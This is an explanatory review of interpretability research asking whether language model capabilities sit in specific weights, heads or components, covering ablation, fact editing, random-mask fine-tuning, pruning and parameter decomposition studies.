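Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in 18 language models and selected the units that responded more strongly to sentences. Ablating these units caused severe losses on language tests, while ablating random units didn't.

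Unlike a plain importance score, the contrast between sentences and made-up words should leave out units that have the same large value on any text. Subtracting a general mask is similar, but sentences and made-up words match each other more closely than mathematics problems and web pages do.

The random control doesn't rule out a general collapse, which would also lower scores on language tests. The researchers tried similar contrasts for reasoning and social skills and found specialised units in some models but not others, which makes a universal layout of skills unlikely.

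### Telling specialisation from fragility

Removing a small set of weights may break every task, which shows that the model is fragile at that point. If it breaks one task and spares others, that is evidence that the weights are specialised, but only if the tests of the other tasks would have revealed general damage.

Multiple-choice exams often fail to detect general damage to a model. Subramanian and colleagues removed the two super weights in OLMo 7B's early layers, and its perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, a level at which a model can't write sensible text. It still scored 60.5% on the school science questions, down from 73.3%, and 62.3% on WinoGrande, down from 67.5%. If the researchers had tested only written mathematics and these two exams, they might have concluded that the super weights were specific to mathematics.

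A stronger test needs two sets of components with opposite effects. Bair and colleagues' results contain such a pair in Llama 3.2 3B, though they don't present it as one:

| Removed from Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Five mathematics heads | 24.8% | 59.2% |
| One head in layer 0 | 64.4% | 23.7% |

Disabling the head in layer 0 harmed MMLU but not GSM8K, which suggests that GSM8K is not simply the more fragile test. MMLU also did not fall with GSM8K when the mathematics heads were disabled, as it should have if those heads kept the whole model working. The 1-billion-parameter Llama shows the same crossover. This pattern is better evidence of specialisation than a fall in any single score. However, it appears at the level of heads, which are far larger than the sets of weights that cause collapse. Five heads in Llama 3.1 8B have about 2.6 million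 weights in the output matrices alone.

The heads' specialities are less certain. Disabling the head in layer 0 reduced MMLU scores to the level of guessing but had no effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One possible reason is that the usual evaluation software scores MMLU by the letter of the answer and ARC-Challenge by its full text, so the head may process answer letters rather than knowledge.

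The mathematics heads may have a similarly narrow job. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work had studied the two most important ones in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model reads a sum, the head in layer 16 tends to attend to the first number and the head in layer 15 to the second. Without these heads, later layers may lack the numbers they need, even if their weights for addition are intact. In preliminary experiments, models did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, so these heads can't do the task by themselves.

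## Tests of whether the located weights hold the capability

Removing weights can show that a model needs them for an ability, but not that they hold it. If those weights did hold the ability, they should also be the best place to change it, and a model reduced to only those weights should keep that ability and lose others. Researchers have tested both predictions, and most of the results count against localisation.

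### Editing facts where tracing finds them

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a fact seems to be stored in a model with where an edit can change it. The tests used 652 facts, such as the location of a university, that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which spoils the answer. It then copies the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers from an intact run into the noisy one. The more this restores the probability of the right answer, the more of the fact those layers seem to carry. The researchers then changed each fact with ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to the feed-forward down matrix of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. With p as the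 probability of the false answer, they scored the edit as

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work, although edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

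That tiny increase is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was therefore still unexplained, yet tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

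Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it shows where the model carries a fact while processing a prompt, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers added. Tracing may therefore locate the fact correctly, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that it has.

### Edits at random heads

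*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later made the same point with a stronger control. It studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Wang and Veitch started from an existing method that trains a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. The method then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a fixed "truthful" direction to their outputs.

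Adding the direction at the chosen heads improved the model's answers much more than adding one at 16 random heads, in a comparison with 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This may not mean that the chosen heads are special, because the method derives the direction from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so it may simply work badly at other heads.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the output matrices of the whole model. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched the full training, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

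A defender of localisation can answer that a trained edit writes something new into the model. All heads write to the residual stream, so many of them can carry the new signal, regardless of which heads the intact model relies on. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probability the model assigns to given answers rather than the text it generates. The result weakens successful edits as evidence for localisation, but it doesn't explain away selective removal, where switching off five random heads did little harm.

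### Training random weights

If a model learns a task through sparse fine-tuning, with only a chosen 0.1% of its weights allowed to change, those weights similarly look like the ones the task needs. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) chose the weights at random instead. They trained three OPT models on 11 language tasks with 1,000 examples each and tuned the learning rate for each method. They applied LoRA and the random masks only to the query and value matrices. The table shows average scores.

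| Weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, training 130,000 randomly chosen weights worked nearly as well as training all 13 billion. The sparsest masks, which select the fewest weights to train, needed learning rates of up to 0.1, at which other methods quickly break down. Earlier studies had usually treated random masks as a weak baseline, possibly because they used an unsuitable learning rate. A deliberately chosen set of weights can beat a random one just because the learning rate suits it better.

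Xu and Zhang also tried training weights along whole columns. The scores were lower and fell faster as the number of weights shrank. They didn't pick the columns by importance, so the experiment didn't test columns with high importance scores. But it suggests that scattered weights give training more freedom than a few rows or columns do, since changes to a single row can affect only one output, and changes to a single column can depend on only one input.

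The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. They drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights. For nearly all the masks, training only those weights worked as well as full training or better. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as expected by chance. Performance held up roughly down to 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

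A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose its output is w₁ + w₂ and training has to raise the output from 4 to 5. Training either weight alone works, so two runs can learn the same behaviour by changing different weights, and neither particular weight has to change.

Adewuyi and colleagues give a similar explanation for large models. They estimate that gradients in the smaller model lie mostly along about 44 directions, which almost any large random set of weights could reproduce. But this can't fully explain where performance breaks down, because at 0.01% the mask still has about 49,000 weights, over a thousand times the number of directions it would need to cover. The argument also assumes that no single weight dominates any of these directions, which is doubtful in models with very uneven importance scores.

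These results weaken any argument that relies only on the success of sparse training, including the one for PIECE, which had no control that trained a random 0.1% of the weights. But fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. Being able to make the adjustment with many different sets of weights doesn't show that the original ability is equally spread out. Xu and Zhang also warn that random masks may struggle on harder tasks.

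### When the choice of weights matters

On some tasks, training chosen weights works clearly better than training random ones. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) selects principal weights after reducing the rank of each matrix. In supervised training on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and four random seeds, training these weights worked much better than training random ones, and also better than full fine-tuning.

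This is the best reply to the random-mask results, but it fits poorly with what Zhu and colleagues found in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where training only the principal weights worked worst. The two studies used different models and may define principal weights slightly differently. Still, if training these weights worked well because they held mathematical ability, it should work well under both kinds of training.

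The amount of data may matter too. *Sparsity Outperforms Low-Rank Projections in Few-Shot Adaptation* (2025) finds that when there are few examples, updating randomly chosen weights generally works better than updating those with the largest gradients. It attributes this to overfitting, because the largest gradients keep moving the model in the same few directions.

Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *MechSparse*, compared ways of choosing whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks for LoRA training. Ministral-8B, a model from Mistral, had to find names in Swahili text and return them in a strict data format. The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both the position and the type of each name:

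| How the researchers chose the components | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|
| Largest activations | 0.539 |
| Causal effect on the answer | 0.511 |
| Largest weights | 0.496 |
| Random | 0.433 |
| Diagonal Fisher score | 0.338 |

Choosing components by causal localisation worked better here than choosing at random, but worse than choosing the most active ones. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that the most active components handle the fixed format, which counts towards the score. Choosing by Fisher score, the method Wu and colleagues used to find theory-of-mind weights, did worse than random choice. With four times as many trainable weights, random choice scored slightly higher (0.600) than causal choice (0.583), and in translation into Swahili the methods performed about equally well, though both comparisons rest on single runs. Choosing components well may therefore help only when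 very few weights are trained.

### Cutting a model down to one skill

If each skill had its own neurons, researchers could make a narrow model by deleting the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in small networks whose skills they had designed.

Each input was a string of 24 bits. Six control bits switched subtasks on or off, and each subtask used three of the remaining 18 bits. The network had to decide whether the number of ones among the bits of all active subtasks was odd or even. It learned the six subtasks separately and in two combinations of three, A and B.

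The researchers measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on A, and deleted the least important ones first. They then trained the network on A alone for 1,000 steps, too few to learn A from scratch. They deleted as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on A. After that, a little training could often restore part of B as well. Some neurons mattered for most subtasks in both groups. Even on the same task, how much the skills overlapped depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks B was permanently lost.

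Extra training could separate them. Michaud and colleagues trained a network further on A with a "group lasso" penalty,

Σ over neurons of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

This penalty pulls as hard on a neuron with small weights as on one with large weights, so it can push neurons that A doesn't need to zero. Afterwards the researchers could delete more neurons without losing A, and B didn't come back at any level of pruning. The extra training can therefore make skills local, but this is little evidence of where they were before.

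Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.2 1B to specialise it in Python code. They scored each neuron and residual-stream dimension by summing weight times gradient over its weights and taking the absolute value. In one comparison, they deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions, either the lowest-scoring ones or random ones, and retrained the model on Python. The model pruned by score started out better, but by the time it matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, after 5,365 steps, the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

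After random pruning, the model recovered its Python ability using the remaining weights, much as LLaMA-2 recovered after losing its core region. If Python had depended on its own set of neurons, the pruning would have deleted about half of them and probably caused lasting damage. The recovery shows that the deleted units could be replaced, but the intact model may still have made special use of them.

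The capability may still be localised, because some of the scores were poor estimates of what deletion does. When the researchers compared the scores with the true effects of deletion, on a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions. The ranking of those dimensions was therefore nearly random, and a better one might have kept its lead. The low correlation is also a reason for caution about ranking whole residual-stream dimensions by first-order scores. The study tested the pruned models only on Python, so pruning by score may also have removed more of the other skills.

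### Communities of modules

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, asked whether models group skills as psychologists do. By pruning LLaMA-2 and two related chat models, they estimated how much each module, a structural part of the network, mattered for various multiple-choice datasets. They also listed the skills that each dataset requires. They then linked skills to modules through the datasets and used a clustering algorithm to sort skills and modules into communities.

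The skill communities didn't match categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition, however much of the model the researchers pruned. Each community of modules had its own mixture of skills, which is some evidence of specialisation. A model might well divide its work in ways that human psychology has no terms for.

Bhandari and colleagues then trained only the modules linked to a set of skills. This changed the weights more than training the same number of random modules, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all the modules worked best. One sentence in the paper's discussion calls skills in language models "more rigidly localized", which contradicts these results. The training test is weak, possibly because almost any large set of weights can learn a task, as results with random masks suggest. In that case, random modules will do well whether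 or not the skill is located in particular modules.

### A component that fills the whole matrix

All these tests use units that the architecture provides, such as single weights, neurons, heads and layers. A skill could be perfectly separate from others and still not match any of them. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, with semicolons between the rows:

W = [4 2; 2 4]

It is the sum of two rank-one components:

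A = [3 3; 3 3] and B = [1 −1; −1 1]

Each component is an outer product uvᵀ, where v sets what the component reads and u what it writes. Component A has v = (1, 1) and u = (3, 3), so it adds the two inputs and writes three times the sum to both outputs. Component B has v = (1, −1) and u = (1, −1), so it reads the difference between the inputs. Both components have nonzero values in every entry of the matrix.

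Now suppose that one task always produces the input (1, 1) and another always produces (1, −1). The table shows the outputs.

| | Task 1, input (1, 1) | Task 2, input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact matrix | (6, 6) | (2, −2) |
| Row 1 removed | (0, 6) | (0, −2) |
| Column 1 removed | (2, 4) | (−2, −4) |
| Component A removed | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

Removing a row or a column damages performance on both tasks. Removing A changes all four weights and eliminates the ability to do the first task, but leaves performance on the second unchanged. An experimenter who removed only rows and columns would conclude that the tasks can't be separated.

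Importance scores would not show the difference either. The inputs have size 1 in both tasks, so multiplying weight by input size gives the same four scores for each. Subtracting one task's mask from the other's, as in the mathematics studies, would therefore leave no weights.

The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer A and B, since we could also split it into its two rows, each of which is also a rank-one component. But then both tasks would need both components, whereas with A and B each task needs only one. If the tasks instead produced the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each would use a single column, and the columns would be the natural components. So whether rows and columns are the right units depends on the data as well as the weights.

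Zhu and colleagues' rotation R of the dimensions inside a head mixed the rows of the value matrix, but it also preserves components. It turns a component uvᵀ of that matrix into (Ru)vᵀ, which is still a single component with the same input direction v.

The curvature of the loss can supply such directions as well. For a change along any component uvᵀ, the assumptions that split a single weight's Fisher score into a row factor and a column factor give

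curvature ≈ average of (u · δ)² × average of (v · x)²

where x is the input and δ the backward signal. Suppose three-quarters of the examples have the input (1, 1) and one quarter (1, −1). Both inputs have an average square of 1, so the diagonal scores can't tell the columns apart. Along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, however, the average squares are 1.5 and 0.5. Curvature thus finds the two patterns that the columns hide. It ranks them by how much they matter over all the data, though, so a direction can score low just because its task is rare.

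### Finding components in trained models

In a real model, nobody knows the components in advance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed searching for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. The search took a lot of computation and its results depended heavily on its settings, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a more practical one.

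In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method can split a matrix into more components than it has rows or columns. In the attention layers, most components spanned several heads. One component in a query matrix responded to certain linking verbs, such as "is", and combined with a component in the key matrix to detect "it" followed by such a verb. So neither the row nor the head was the natural unit in this model.

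Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter test than ordinary ablation to check whether a component is needed. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the same output. Switching off both changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary, but switching off only one shifts the output by 5. The researchers look for the combination of seemingly unnecessary components whose removal does the most damage, and train the decomposition to limit that damage. According to a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, this step seemed important for finding the parts that affect the output, which casts some doubt on subnetworks found without it.

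Larger models are harder to test. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) note that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and they narrow the choice by tying each component to a feature in the model's activations. They tested this on one matrix in each of three models. In the largest, Qwen3-8B, they used 36,864 components for an attention output matrix with 4,096 rows.

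In a test of whether components had a clear meaning, a language model read four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, then tried to pick the odd one out. For a feed-forward matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time with the new method and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The older method may do better with more tuning, but nobody has shown that it gives meaningful components in models of this size.

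Decomposition is in one sense the best case for localisation. If removing a component destroys one skill and spares the rest, the skill has a location in the weights, even if a heat map would not show it. But these methods train their components to be few and separable, so those properties may partly result from the training objective. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by studying single weights as they are.

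### Models trained to have few weights

Training can force most of a model's weights to zero from the start. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied two models trained this way, one on Python code with about 99% of its weights at zero, and one on simple stories with about 98% at zero. They compared these with a dense model that had the same architecture as the story model, and with Pythia-70M, an ordinary small pre-trained model.

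They removed one non-zero feed-forward weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and measured the share of the lost performance that returned. They called this recovery. They did the same with the weight on only where the rule did not apply, and called that the inverse:

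score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the text. To pass the strictest test, a weight needed a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text. The table shows the share of weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
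| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Forcing most weights to zero made the remaining ones about six times as likely to have a stable, describable role. In the Python model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers. Some of its nine input weights matter for single digits, for example, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

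The researchers also used repeated sampling to measure reliability, the share of the variance in the weights' interpretability scores that remains after subtracting the variance caused by the choice of text. Reliability was about 85% to 90% in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia, an ordinary dense model. More than half of the variance in Pythia's scores therefore came from the choice of text. A study that scores weights on one dataset and names them after a skill risks mistaking the effects of that dataset for differences between the weights.

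Pythia's low reliability may come partly from weak effects rather than unstable roles. Removing one of its weights hardly changes the loss, so noise makes up more of each score. The rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes. They could also refer only to nearby tokens, so they miss weights that respond to meaning or to longer stretches of text.

The most useful objection for localisation is that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim picked weights at random from the feed-forward layers, while capability studies pick the top 1% or even the top 0.001%. A random sample would rarely include those weights, so a few exceptional weights could have a stable role even if typical dense weights don't. Running the same resampling test on the top-scoring weights for arithmetic or theory of mind would show whether they do.
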